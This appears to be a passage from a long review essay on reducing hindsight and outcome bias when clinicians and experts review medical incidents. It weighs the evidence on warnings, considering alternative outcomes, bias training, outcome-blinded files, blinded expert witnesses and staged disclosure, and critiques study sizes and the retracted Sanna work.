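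Even an accurate figure for the average bias would not solve the problem. In Fischhoff's example, the third group was given a typical figure of ten points, but a ten-point correction would be too small for Aladdin and far too large for the number of dwarfs in *Snow White*, which nearly everyone knew. The bad outcome also shifted the Dutch doctors' risk estimates by different amounts from case to case, so a reviewer who always made the same correction would get some cases wrong.

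People do recover their earlier view if they come to believe the answer was false. Hasher, Attig and Alba (1981), in *I knew it all along*, disrupted the bias by discrediting the answers participants had received. Fischhoff describes a related experiment by Ross and colleagues, in which people received false scores for telling genuine suicide notes from fake ones. They still believed in their supposed ability after an ordinary debriefing, but a session that also explained why such impressions persist largely removed the belief. In both experiments the information was false or participants had come to think so, whereas a reviewer has to set aside a death that he or she knows occurred.

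### The wording of the instruction

Kamin and Rachlinski tested a warning in a mock trial. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates followed a half-hour recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city could hire a winter operator for $100,000 a year to raise the bridge if a flood threatened. A flood would cost $1 million, so hiring the operator was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. The foresight group heard the evidence at a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. Two hindsight groups heard matching evidence at a trial after a flood and decided whether the city was liable for not hiring one.

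In the foresight group, 6 of 25 students (24%) thought the precaution was necessary. In the ordinary hindsight group, 15 of 26 (57.7%) did. Before the evidence, the judge warned the other hindsight group that the accident might make the probability hard to assess. At the end, the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20. The judge also asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. Of this group, 14 of 25 (56.0%) held the city liable.

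The judge had also told both hindsight groups to base the probability on the information available when the city made its decision. The 57.7% therefore comes from people who had already received a simple instruction to disregard the outcome. This agrees with Fischhoff's 1975 finding that asking people to ignore the ending left most of the bias in place.

Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the students may have missed the longer warning during the trial, or may never have thought of any alternatives because nobody required them to state one. The experiment was also small and could have missed a moderate benefit, since the margin of error on the difference between the two hindsight groups is roughly 27 percentage points in either direction.

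In an experiment on lawsuits against auditors, Clarkson, Emby and Watt (*Debiasing the Outcome Effect*, 2002) found that a simple warning about outcome information was only weakly effective. Two stronger instructions significantly reduced the effect of a bad outcome on ratings of the auditor's judgment. One stressed that using the outcome was an error of reasoning, and the other stressed how serious the evaluation was.

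*I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reproduces a weak and a strong version of a warning about hindsight bias. The weak one defined the bias and mentioned that researchers had found it in jurors' evaluations of auditors. The strong one added that jurors knew things the auditors could not have known, such as that a recession would deepen, and called using that knowledge "certainly inappropriate and unfair".

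The difference makes sense if some evaluators think outcomes should count, as most participants did in the replication of the bypass case. A definition of the bias gives them no reason to change their ratings, but being told that judging by outcomes is unfair directly challenges their standard. This may also explain why an instruction could change opinions of a decision more than estimates of risk, since people can choose whether to hold a bad result against someone but not how obvious it seems.

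Conklin argues that earlier warnings failed because they came after the facts of the case had influenced people. In a test of this idea, 132 people recruited online read about either a prank that led to a heart attack or a political rally that led to two killings. Half first read a warning that people overestimate the likelihood of events they know to have happened. On average, people estimated the likelihood of injury at 56.0% without the warning and 41.9% with it.

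That is a large difference, but the experiment had no foresight group, so 41.9% could be close to what people who did not know the outcome would estimate, or well below it. Telling people that their estimates are too high encourages them to pick a smaller number, whether or not the outcome has influenced them. Conklin did not give anyone the same warning after the case, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of timing. The judge in Kamin and Rachlinski's trial gave the first warning before any witness spoke, and it did not help.

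Telling people to ignore information can also backfire. Conklin cites research on reactance, a tendency to resist pressure on one's judgment, indicating that such an instruction may make people rely on the information more. In a mock patent case, an instruction to avoid hindsight was ineffective.

### Novices and forensic professionals

Weber and colleagues got a better result with an instruction that gave a reason and appeared just before participants made their rating. They recruited 52 first-year psychology students and 49 psychologists and psychiatrists who regularly worked with offenders. All read half a page about a young man who had served a prison sentence for murdering his mother. The text described him as a fairly low risk for further violence. Participants rated his risk of reoffending at the time of his release on a scale from 0 to 100.

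The researchers randomly divided each group into three. One third received no further information, and another learned that the man had committed a violent offence after his release. The last third also learned this, but read that they should ignore it because nobody could have known it at the time of the assessment. The table gives the average risk ratings, with the number of participants in brackets.

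| | No outcome | New offence | New offence and instruction to disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57.4 (17) | 78.5 (19) | 63.9 (16) |
| Professionals | 44.6 (14) | 49.7 (22) | 45.2 (13) |

Among the novices, knowing about the offence raised the rating by 21 points, and the instruction removed about two thirds of that increase. The instructed novices did not differ significantly from those who did not know about the offence. But with only 16 people, the data are also consistent with a remaining bias of up to about 18 points. At least one of the 16 put the risk at 100.

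The professionals showed no significant bias, but this result is weak because their three groups had only 13 to 22 members. After an adjustment for gender, the offence raised their ratings by 5 points, with a standard error of 7.6. The true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 20, and a rise of 20 would be almost as large as the novices' bias. Weber and colleagues analysed novices and professionals separately, but the difference between the two effects is about 17 points with a standard error of nearly 10, so the experiment does not firmly establish that the professionals were less biased.

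Weber and colleagues suggest that forensic training may already have taught the professionals to guard against such biases, and that lawyers, judges and colleagues routinely scrutinise their assessments. Asked afterwards, 85% of the professionals said they were aware of cognitive bias in forensic work, compared with 37% of the student novices. The forensic psychiatrists in the earlier American experiment also seemed less affected than their colleagues. But explicit warnings have so often failed that awareness is a doubtful explanation, and only 19 of the 49 professionals had formally specialised in forensic work. The professionals also differed from the novices in age and education.

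Because the professionals showed no clear bias, the experiment cannot show whether the instruction would help professionals who are biased. Weber and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Giroux and colleagues, which suggests that attempts to reduce hindsight bias are more promising with mock jurors than with judges. The task was also easier in one respect than an incident review, because participants assessed an offender's risk from a short text and did not have to judge whether a colleague had been wrong to release him.

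### General training

An organisation could instead train its staff to recognise biases before they review anything. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials of such training, with a total of 10,941 students. They pooled 41 of the trials and found a small average benefit (Hedges' *g* = 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). Hedges' *g* is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples.

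That figure averages over many biases, and the published summary gives no separate result for hindsight, so it doesn't estimate how much training would reduce hindsight bias. Most of the studies tried to reduce biases in students, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and Swaryandini and colleagues leave open whether the benefits extend beyond the classroom. In a more direct test, which Weber and colleagues cite, Scurich and colleagues found in 2023 that specialised training did not reduce hindsight bias among lay adults.

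Michael Noetel, who worked on the meta-analysis, says in a University of Queensland announcement (2025) that hands-on practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain what a bias is. The effect of training may fade, since Weber and colleagues cite evidence that a bias gradually returns unless people repeat the exercise that reduced it.

It is hard to give reviewers feedback on hindsight bias. A student who makes an error in probability can see the right answer, but a reviewer who overrates how foreseeable a death was cannot learn what rating they would have given without knowing that the patient died. The closest substitute is ratings from colleagues who read the same file without the outcome, which a hospital would have to collect separately.

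## Does considering other possible outcomes reduce the bias?

A warning gives reviewers no way to recover the view they would have had without knowing the outcome. Considering the alternative gives them the specific task of naming or explaining other outcomes before they judge. The reviewer reads the file, including the ending, names another way the case could have ended, and writes down how the facts available at the time could have led to it. The reviewer then estimates how likely the real outcome was or rates the decision. In one experiment, students who had read that the British won the war in Nepal had to list ways the Gurkas could have won.

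The technique has three main versions. People can explain how a different outcome could have happened, such as how a patient who died might have survived. They can list evidence for each possible outcome, including the real one. Or they can state a judgment and then argue against it. For example, a reviewer who thinks a death was foreseeable would write down the best reasons for thinking it was not. Researchers have also supplied a different outcome instead of asking people to think of one.

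Considering other possible outcomes is meant to counteract a side effect of explanation, which is that explaining an event can make it seem more likely. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe an experiment by Ross and colleagues in which participants read the histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. Participants knew the event was hypothetical, but still thought it more likely after explaining it. Incident reviewers run the same risk when they write a causal account of a real harm, and explaining a second outcome might offset it.

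### Early tests

Slovic and Fischhoff tested the first version in *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977). Their participants read about scientific experiments with two possible results. Those who learned the result of the first trial were more confident that later trials would repeat it than a foresight group was. Having to explain the result that did not occur reduced the bias but did not remove it. The only replication that FORRT records, with 608 people, repeated the experiment that demonstrated the bias and did not test the remedy.

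*Eliminating the hindsight bias* (Arkes, Faust and colleagues, 1988) tested the second version on 194 neuropsychologists, who read a case history and gave probabilities for three possible diagnoses. Those in the hindsight groups learned that one diagnosis was correct and gave the probabilities they thought they would have assigned without knowing it. Some of them first had to write one reason why each diagnosis might be right. Fewer people showed the bias when they had to give reasons (chi-square 4.12, *N* = 140, *p* < .05).

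That test result gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If the groups with and without reasons were equal in size, the observed share of people showing the bias differed by at most about 17 percentage points, for example 60% against 43%. The margin of error is almost as large, so the true difference could be from nearly zero to about 33 points. Counting the people who showed the bias also doesn't measure how far their probability estimates moved.

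The word "eliminating" in the title therefore overstates the result. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) cites both papers as evidence that the technique can weaken the bias but does not eliminate it. The task still suits clinical reviewers well, because doctors already list competing diagnoses and the evidence for each.

In *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, a master's thesis that surveys possible remedies, Gordon (2014) describes considering other possible outcomes as the most consistently successful mental technique for reducing hindsight bias. Gordon adds that people must write the alternatives down, because merely asking them to consider some is ineffective. The evidence for that condition is Kamin and Rachlinski's small mock trial, in which the request to think of alternatives was only one part of a longer warning. But written answers also let a hospital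 check whether the reviewer did the task.

### Why it might work

Hirt and Markman set out three possible explanations. The first is that explaining one alternative shows people that the outcome was less predictable than they thought, so they imagine further possibilities and judge each by how easily they can picture it happening. The second is that people choose a point midway between the two outcomes they have explained. The third is that explaining two incompatible outcomes leaves people unsure what to think, so they choose the middle of the scale.

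Only the first predicts real correction, meaning a return to the judgment people would have made without the bias, wherever on the scale that lies. The other two predict only answers nearer the middle of the scale. Suppose a foresight group puts the chance of a complication at 5% and a hindsight group puts it at 15%. A reviewer who explains both the complication and an uneventful recovery, then settles on a middle answer, might end up near 50%. That is much further from the foresight group's estimate than the biased 15% was, even though it sounds balanced.

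To separate the three explanations, Hirt and Markman had 307 students judge whether a taste for risk is related to success as a firefighter. The students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, each of whom had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the evidence showed no relationship. Some students explained why one possible relationship (positive, negative or none) might exist, and others explained two in turn. They then rated the relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning none.

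Students who explained nothing gave an average rating of 8.2. The average was 5.9 among those who explained only a negative relationship, 8.1 among those who explained only the absence of a relationship, and 10.1 among those who explained only a positive one. In all six groups that explained two possibilities, the average was between 8.2 and 8.9, close to that of students who explained nothing.

The results fit the first explanation best. If students who explained both a negative relationship and no relationship had split the difference, their ratings would have averaged about 7.0, halfway between 5.9 and 8.1. They averaged 8.2 or 8.5, depending on which they explained first. If explaining both had made the students uncertain, their ratings would have moved to 7 and their confidence would have dropped, but the ratings stayed reliably above 7 and they were as confident as the other students.

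The technique did not correct the students' prior beliefs. The evidence showed no relationship between risk-taking and success as a firefighter, so the right answer was 7, but even students who had explained nothing gave answers that were too high. A second explanation removed the effect of the first but left the belief that firefighters benefit from taking risks. Similarly, a reviewer who corrects for the outcome returns to their earlier opinion of the procedure, which may have been wrong.

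A second experiment tested whether the technique works by reminding people of facts they had neglected. In it, 548 students read about two fictional high school football teams and predicted the result of their next game. Students who explained why one team might win convincingly shifted their predictions toward that team. Those who explained both a convincing and a narrow win by that team showed no such shift, even though the facts they remembered still favoured it. So people can correct a judgment without first recalling a balanced set of evidence.

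That result suggests that the second explanation doesn't have to lead to a different outcome. Roese and Vohs likewise conclude that considering other causes of the same outcome can reduce hindsight bias. An investigator who attributes a death to a missed drug interaction could ask what else might have caused the death. Investigators should ask this anyway, and the answer may weaken the impression that one visible chain of events led straight to the death.

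Hirt and Markman could not say why people keep looking for possibilities after the second explanation. It might start them thinking, or it might make them worry about being wrong. They cite an experiment by Schuette and Fazio in which people evaluated evidence without the usual bias when they expected to justify their judgments and have them compared with experts' judgments. However, Gordon cites work by Kennedy in which telling people they would be accountable for their judgments had no effect on hindsight bias. Asking reviewers to sign their reports is therefore unlikely to work as a substitute for the writing task.

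### Choosing a plausible alternative

Hirt and Markman's third experiment tested whether the alternative outcome has to be plausible. During the 1993 baseball season, 115 fans read detailed reports on the seven teams in one division of the National League. Most of them then explained how the Montreal Expos might finish first, and some of these also explained how another team might. The other team was either a reasonable candidate (the St. Louis Cardinals or the Chicago Cubs) or the Florida Marlins, who were in their first season, when new teams usually do very badly. All the fans then estimated the chance that the Expos would finish first.

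| What the fans explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Expos only | 69% |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% |

Explaining a win by a second team removed most or all of the bias when that team was a plausible winner, but made no reliable difference when it was the Marlins. People's estimates for the Expos stayed higher the less plausible they found the second team. People who chose their own alternative showed as little bias as any other group, so reviewers may not need someone else to supply one.

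The fans' predicted rankings support the idea that one alternative brings others to mind. The Philadelphia Phillies were leading the division at the time. People who had explained only a win by the Expos placed the Phillies third on average, but those who had also explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs placed them second, although the task had not mentioned the Phillies.

Reviewers of a bad outcome can usually find a plausible alternative easily. If 2% of patients suffer a certain complication, the obvious alternative is that nothing goes wrong, which staff had good reason to expect. The choice is harder when the patient was already gravely ill. A full recovery may then be implausible, and explaining how it might have happened could leave the reviewer just as convinced that the patient's death was predictable. A death some weeks later or a different complication would be a better choice.

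A reviewer who knows that another outcome was plausible still doesn't know how much weight to give it. Gordon suggests looking up how similar cases ended, a method that planners call reference class forecasting. A surgical reviewer would choose a group of comparable patients, find out how often each outcome occurred, and use those rates to adjust a first impression of the case. Gordon warns that hindsight could still affect which patients seem comparable, and that some events are too unusual to have a meaningful comparison group. Researchers have done little to test the method as a remedy for hindsight bias.

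All three of Hirt and Markman's experiments concerned predictions or general beliefs, and the outcomes people explained were hypothetical. A reviewer knows that the harm really happened, and the effect of that knowledge may be harder to offset. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how the technique works than about how much it would help in an incident review.

### When a longer list backfires

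Sanna and colleagues expected a long list of alternative outcomes to work less well than a short one, because people also draw conclusions from how hard a task feels. In earlier work by Schwarz and others, people who recalled twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six. Twelve examples were hard to find, and people seem to have concluded from this that they could not be very assertive. The pattern reversed when they could blame the difficulty on distracting background music.

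Sanna and colleagues applied this idea to the story of the war in Nepal. In their first experiment, 56 students read the passage. The foresight group estimated one side's chance of winning. The others learned that one side had won, then listed either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won. They then estimated the chance that the other side could have won. The researchers subtracted this figure from 100% to get the chance of the reported outcome.

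A second experiment, with 79 students, added a group that knew the outcome but listed nothing. This time the students estimated the chance of the reported outcome directly, answering as if they did not know who had won. The table shows each group's average estimate.

| | No outcome given | Outcome, no list | Outcome, two thoughts | Outcome, ten thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45% | not tested | 55% | 76% |
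| Second experiment | 48% | 58% | 54% | 68% |

Asking students to list ten thoughts doubled the bias in the second experiment. Knowing the outcome raised their estimate by 20 points, compared with 10 points when students listed nothing. Students asked for ten thoughts listed 8.8 on average, and only 6.7 in the first experiment. They rated the difficulty at a median of 6 out of 7, compared with 3 among those asked for two. Sanna and colleagues conclude that the students took this difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have ended differently.

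The quality of the thoughts may also have mattered. A list of ten probably contains more far-fetched ideas than a list of two, such as one student's suggestion of assassinating British commanders. Hirt and Markman's baseball experiment suggests that far-fetched alternatives do not reduce the bias, though the implausible team in that experiment did not measurably increase it either. Students who found listing thoughts harder also gave higher estimates, but the correlation of .78 combines the two groups. It therefore partly reflects the difference between them and is weaker evidence that difficulty mattered than it appears.

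The paper is often cited as showing that a short list works, but the evidence for this is weak. In the second experiment, listing two thoughts lowered the average estimate by only 4 points compared with listing nothing, and the difference was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from an increase of about 5 points to a reduction of about 13, which would more than remove the bias. Sanna and colleagues acknowledge in their results that listing two thoughts did not reduce the bias compared with no list. In their discussion, however, they present the short list as a success because that group's estimates did not differ significantly from the foresight group's either. With only 19 students in each of those groups, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the bias had gone.

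The story is also a poor test of whether students really corrected the bias. The foresight group's average was close to 50%, so students who chose the middle of the scale because they were unsure would have appeared to correct it. Uncertainty cannot explain the result for ten thoughts, because those estimates moved away from the middle.

*Debiasing the hindsight bias* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2003), a follow-up, reports the same backfire with a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election. Participants listed either four or twelve ways the event could have turned out differently, and listing twelve increased the bias. The increase disappeared when participants attributed the difficulty of listing twelve to their own lack of knowledge, and their estimates then tended in the opposite direction.

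The follow-up is not an independent replication, since Lawrence Sanna was the first author of both papers, and problems reported in his work are a reason to want one. Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another researcher, Uri Simonsohn, presented evidence of odd statistical patterns in Sanna's work (Retraction Watch, 2012). By January 2013, journals had retracted eight of his papers, according to *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (Retraction Watch, 2013). The eighth was about feelings of ease in judgments of the past, a topic close to that of the hindsight experiments, and its data were invalid, according to the retraction notice. A journal also retracted one of his papers from 2003, as *“Invalid data” prompt retraction of another paper from psychologist Sanna* describes.

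Those two notices concern other papers, and neither says that the hindsight data were invalid. But *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), a Replication Index blog post, says that the extent of the problem remains unclear because nobody investigated the case as thoroughly as a similar one in the Netherlands. The backfire effect should therefore count as unconfirmed. Research on belief perseverance, in which people keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false, gives the general idea some support, although it did not measure hindsight bias. In that research, listing many reasons for an alternative outcome also left people more attached to the original belief than listing a few did.

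Reviewers should be asked for one or two alternative outcomes that staff could reasonably have expected, but not required to list more. Even if the backfire effect turns out not to be real, longer lists take more of the reviewer's time, and nobody has shown that they work better. A reviewer who can't think of any alternative should consult someone who knows the procedure better before concluding that the outcome was inevitable.

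### Professional judges and unprompted use

The technique may not work for every kind of professional. Gordon cites a 1997 experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which it did not appear to help professional judges evaluating auditors. Anderson and colleagues speculated that experience of judging past events makes judges unwilling to consider hypothetical ones. If so, the same could apply to people who investigate incidents full time. But this is a single finding, and the neuropsychologists did benefit from a similar task.

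The two experiments also measured different things. The neuropsychologists estimated probabilities, as did participants in the experiments by Slovic and Fischhoff and by Sanna and colleagues, whereas the judges evaluated other people's work. Outcome bias can occur even when everyone knows the exact risk, as in the bypass case. A reviewer who has written down how a patient might have survived could therefore accept that the death was unlikely and still think less of the surgeon because the patient died.

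A hospital would also like reviewers to think of alternatives without a form prompting them. In *Learning to Consider Alternative Causes*, Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether practice has this effect. Participants read summaries of five psychology studies, each comparing two groups. Those in the foresight condition learned one group's average score, estimated the other's, suggested possible causes and then saw the correct figure. Those in the hindsight condition saw both averages at the start and said what they would have estimated.

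A week later, the participants worked on new studies. Munnich and colleagues tested whether they would now make better estimates or consider more causes without a prompt, and whether the foresight participants would benefit more because they had received feedback. The published abstract gives no results, so it does not show whether the habit carries over. Gordon also listed the effect of practice as a question for further research, and suggested that regular use might make the technique part of an organisation's culture. Until there is evidence that reviewers keep up the habit on their own, every case form should include the prompt before the space for the rating.

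## What changes when reviewers are not told the outcome?

In an outcome-blinded review, reviewers never learn the outcome because the file they receive stops at the decision. A reviewer assessing an emergency department discharge, for example, would see the symptoms, test results and notes up to the moment of discharge, but not whether the patient came back. Reviewers therefore don't have to work out how far the outcome has shifted their judgment and then undo that effect, as they do when they know the outcome and rely on warnings or lists of alternatives.

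Some of the short-case experiments indicate how much hiding the outcome could change reviewers' judgments, because they included doctors who read no ending. In the Dutch abdominal pain case, those doctors approved of the care almost twice as often as doctors who read that the case ended badly. But the researchers had written the cases, so they could hide the outcome by leaving off the last sentence. This would be harder with a real record, which mentions the outcome in many places. No trial appears to have randomly assigned real incident reviews to files with or without the outcome.

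### How to make a blinded file

A New Zealand committee reviewed cases of babies born in 2010 and 2011 who developed encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function that can follow a shortage of oxygen during labour. It concluded that staff had often misread the fetal heart-rate tracings or failed to act on them. But it noted that its reviewers could not assess the tracings fairly because they knew what had happened to the babies.

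Farquhar, Armstrong and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician Identification of Birth Asphyxia Using Intrapartum Cardiotocography*, therefore had five obstetricians and five midwives read tracings without that knowledge. The researchers randomly mixed tracings from 35 of the affected babies with 105 from healthy babies. Each tracing covered the second-to-last hour before birth, when staff still had time to act. The readers received a short history that included examination findings, the strength of contractions and any pain relief. They knew only that they were taking part in a quality improvement project. For each tracing, they completed a standard form, classified the tracing as normal, suspicious or abnormal, and wrote a plan for the mother's care.

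Because the file stopped before the birth, reviewers also did not see how the baby was delivered. The delivery method would have been a strong clue, since 46% of the affected babies were born by caesarean, compared with 21% of the healthy ones. In other cases, the next blood test or a transfer to intensive care could reveal the outcome, so the file should stop at the moment of the decision under review. If a case involves several decisions, the reviewer can judge each one before receiving the next part of the record. The file should leave out statements that staff wrote after the event, even if they describe what happened earlier, because the staff already knew the outcome when they wrote them.

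The person who prepares the file can also pass on the bias. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* describes this problem in clinical trials. Even if a committee does not know which treatment a patient received, a researcher who does know may overstate or understate parts of the case when describing it. Similarly, a hospital coordinator who knows that a patient died may fill a summary with remarks that look like warnings in hindsight. It is safer to give reviewers the original records and limit the coordinator to setting the cut-off and removing names. If a long record needs a summary, someone who does not know the outcome should write it.

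Even when the outcome has been removed from a file, the request for a review suggests that something went wrong. Robinson and Mehta (2021) point out in *Bias in Radiology Litigation* that lawyers do not send experts the records of unremarkable patients. The type of complaint can reveal more, since a reviewer who receives a file labelled "delayed diagnosis" knows that the patient had a diagnosable condition. The remedy is to mix in similar cases that ended well and ask the same questions about all of them.

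The New Zealand results show why these comparison cases matter. The table gives the average across the ten readers, with the lowest and highest individual figures in brackets. "Immediate action" meant testing the baby's blood or delivering the baby at once.

| | Affected babies | Healthy babies |
|---|---|---|
| Reader called the tracing abnormal | 75% (63–91%) | 33% (23–47%) |
| Reader recommended immediate action | 41% (23–57%) | 13% (1–35%) |

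The same readers called a third of the healthy babies' tracings abnormal, so the 75% is weaker evidence against the staff who did not act than it looks on its own. The healthy cases also matter when judging individual readers. One reader recommended immediate action for 54% of the affected babies and 35% of the healthy ones, while another did so for 29% and 1%, so the first was not necessarily more alert.

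On average, the ten readers, whose median experience was 16 years, did not recommend immediate action for 59% of the affected babies. If a reviewer who knew the outcome had written that any competent colleague would have acted at once, the reviewer would have been wrong about these ten. Nobody read the tracings knowing the outcome, so the experiment cannot show how much blinding changed the readers' answers.

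The blinded readers also disagreed a good deal. When they assessed 30 of the tracings again a year later, they matched their own earlier classifications between 63% and 93% of the time. Agreement between pairs of readers about immediate action ranged from 0.08 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even without hindsight, a single reviewer may reach a verdict that another would reverse.

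### Thirty-one radiologists and a disputed scan

In an American lawsuit over a CT scan of an injured patient's spine, four radiologists hired by the plaintiff identified fractures of the T3 and T10 vertebrae and a 1 mm widening of the joints at T10, none of which the original radiologist had reported. The widening was the central issue in the lawsuit, according to Live Science's *Use of Expert Testimony Questioned in Malpractice*, and the parties settled.

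In *Objective Determination of Standard of Care* (2010), Semelka, Ryan and colleagues sent the scan to 31 radiologists who did not know about the lawsuit or the patient's outcome. They included five other scans: one from another patient with major injuries, three from randomly selected emergency patients, and one as a control. The radiologists read all six as they would in ordinary emergency work. None reported the T3 fracture or the widening, while 19 (61%) reported the T10 fracture.

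Careless reading probably doesn't explain why all 31 radiologists missed the widening. In the other major injury case, 30 of the 31 found everything, as HealthDay reports, and all of them identified the three obvious problems in the control scan. If these radiologists were typical of their profession, the result suggests that at most about one radiologist in ten would notice the widening. That is good evidence that the original reader's failure to report it was not unusual.

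The result for the T10 fracture is less favourable to the original reader, because most of the blinded radiologists saw something he or she had not reported. Blinding therefore does not automatically clear the person under review. It shows what proportion of colleagues notice a finding, but a court or professional body still has to decide whether it is negligent to miss something that six in ten notice.

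The comparison also cannot show that hindsight misled the four experts. Semelka and colleagues did not randomly assign some radiologists to read the same scans knowing the outcome, and the experts differed from the 31 in other ways. Lawyers had selected and paid the experts, and later scans may have shown them where to look. Live Science also suggests that they may have been better at spotting a subtle injury.

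Payment and selection could account for a large gap between reviewers' findings even without hindsight. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) cites a comparison of X-ray readings in asbestos cases. Radiologists retained by the plaintiffs' lawyers found abnormalities 95.9% of the time, while a panel described as independent found them 4.5% of the time. The defendants' lawyers had retained that panel, so neither figure is a neutral standard.

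### Blinding expert witnesses

Durand, Robertson and colleagues (2014), in *Expert witness blinding strategies to mitigate bias in radiology malpractice cases*, reviewed the legal and medical literature on expert witness bias. They argue that suitable blinding could greatly reduce or eliminate many of these biases. They list hindsight and outcome bias, as well as biases that come from how lawyers choose experts, pay them and draw them onto a team. Preventing bias from an expert's loyalty to the client requires hiding who the client is, because hiding the outcome does not affect that loyalty.

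Robinson and Mehta describe three ways to blind an expert radiologist in a lawsuit. In the "sub-rosa" approach, someone disguises the disputed scan as a current patient's and slips it into the expert's daily work. This comes closest to the original reader's situation, but hospital systems generally do not allow staff to store information they know to be false. Someone would also have to play the referring doctor if the expert called.

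In the other two approaches, a neutral intermediary mixes the disputed scan into a small set of similar scans with names removed. The expert knows that at least one of the scans is the subject of a lawsuit, but not which. In a "second read", the expert interprets each scan from scratch. In an "oversight" review, the expert also sees each original report and says whether it met the standard of care.

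A second read shows what another radiologist notices, but a radiologist can miss something without being negligent. In an oversight review, an expert judges directly whether the original report was acceptable, but that report may influence the expert's own reading, for instance by describing a faint shadow as normal.

*Start-up takes aim at bias in expert witness testimony*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a commercial version in which the expert grades each report from A to F. The set contains the disputed scan and six to 12 others, so an expert guessing at random would pick out the disputed one 8% to 14% of the time. Robinson and Mehta, who run the company that sells this service, say that lawyers had used these methods in more than 130 lawsuits by 2021 and found them reliable, but do not report testing whether the opinions were more accurate.

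Robertson and Yokum tested whether blinding makes experts more persuasive. They showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial in which two medical experts testified. In some versions, one of the experts had reviewed the case without knowing which side had requested the opinion. When neither expert was blinded, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. Blinding an expert doubled the odds of a verdict for that expert's side. From the 46% baseline, this would mean that about 63% of jurors find negligence when the plaintiff's expert is blinded, and about 30% when the doctor's expert is.

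This experiment hid the client but not the outcome, and it measured credibility instead of accuracy, so its result is not evidence about hindsight. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses*, a follow-up with deliberating juries, also found that jurors considered blinded experts more credible. If juries trust the label "blinded" this much, a badly blinded review could do more damage than an openly partisan one.

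Lawyers can also choose whether to use the opinion. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, which promotes the method, explains that the intermediary finds an expert, passes on the facts of the case and returns a written report to the lawyer. A lawyer who dislikes the report can drop it and hire an ordinary expert, usually without the other side finding out. The intermediary states under oath that only one blinded expert was consulted, which prevents lawyers from trying several and keeping the best. But most blinded opinions that reach a court will still favor the side that paid for them. A hospital could avoid this selection by keeping every blinded review on file.

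### Case conferences without the ending

Hospitals have a much older form of group review, the morbidity and mortality conference, in which doctors discuss complications and deaths. Some of these conferences initially withhold the outcome. *Year-to-year trends in emergency medicine morbidity and mortality cases* (2019) describes weekly one-hour meetings at an American emergency department, each covering two or three cases. The junior doctor who treated the patient presents the events in order, with their times, to an audience that does not know the outcome. The audience asks questions along the way, and the senior doctor involved joins the discussion.

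This format gives the audience roughly the information the staff had at each point and lets them consider what they would do before they hear what happened next. Interruptions can spoil the presentation, but saving all questions for the end would make it harder to examine whether each action was timely.

The outcome is only partly concealed. The department refers all cases with significant harm, unexplained deaths or dramatic and unusual features, so the audience has good reason to expect something went wrong. The department's senior doctors also take part in the first round of quality reviews, so some of them may already have seen the case. Adding a few cases that ended well would make the outcome harder to guess.

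The department presented 350 cases in this way between 2014 and 2017, but nobody compared the audience's judgments with those of colleagues who knew the endings. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* finds no definitive evidence that such meetings achieve their aims in education or improvement, partly because it is hard to separate their effect on patients from the effects of everything else a hospital does.

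### Judging first and learning the outcome later

Under staged disclosure, a reviewer learns the outcome only after recording a judgment, and may then revise that judgment on the record. Forensic scientists developed a similar procedure, called sequential unmasking, for comparing evidence. A DNA analyst interprets the crime scene sample and records which genetic markers it contains before seeing the suspect's profile. An analyst who saw the profile first might read a faint or ambiguous marker as a match.

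Some lawyers already use staged disclosure with medical experts. In *When radiologists get it wrong* (Hendry, 2026), an article produced in partnership with a Canadian law firm, a partner at the firm recommends that experts first read the scans without knowing the outcome, later laboratory results or any complications. The experts then receive the wider clinical context and assess whether the original report expressed enough uncertainty. The partner's reasons are partly tactical, because an expert who reached a conclusion before learning the outcome is harder to attack for hindsight bias.

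In Reif and colleagues' European experiment on fetal heart-rate tracings, professionals also read the tracings first without the babies' blood results and then with them. In the blinded readings, the share classed as pathological was about 21 percentage points higher for the babies with the most acidic blood than for the healthiest. Once the professionals knew the blood results, the gap grew to about 53 points. The first judgment needs to be on record because anyone who saw only the later readings would greatly overestimate how well the professionals could tell the two groups of babies apart using the tracings alone.

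The blinded reading always came first in that experiment, and 30 of the 123 professionals did not complete the second round, so part of the change could have other causes. In an incident review, the blinded reading has to come first, because reviewers cannot forget the outcome once they know it.

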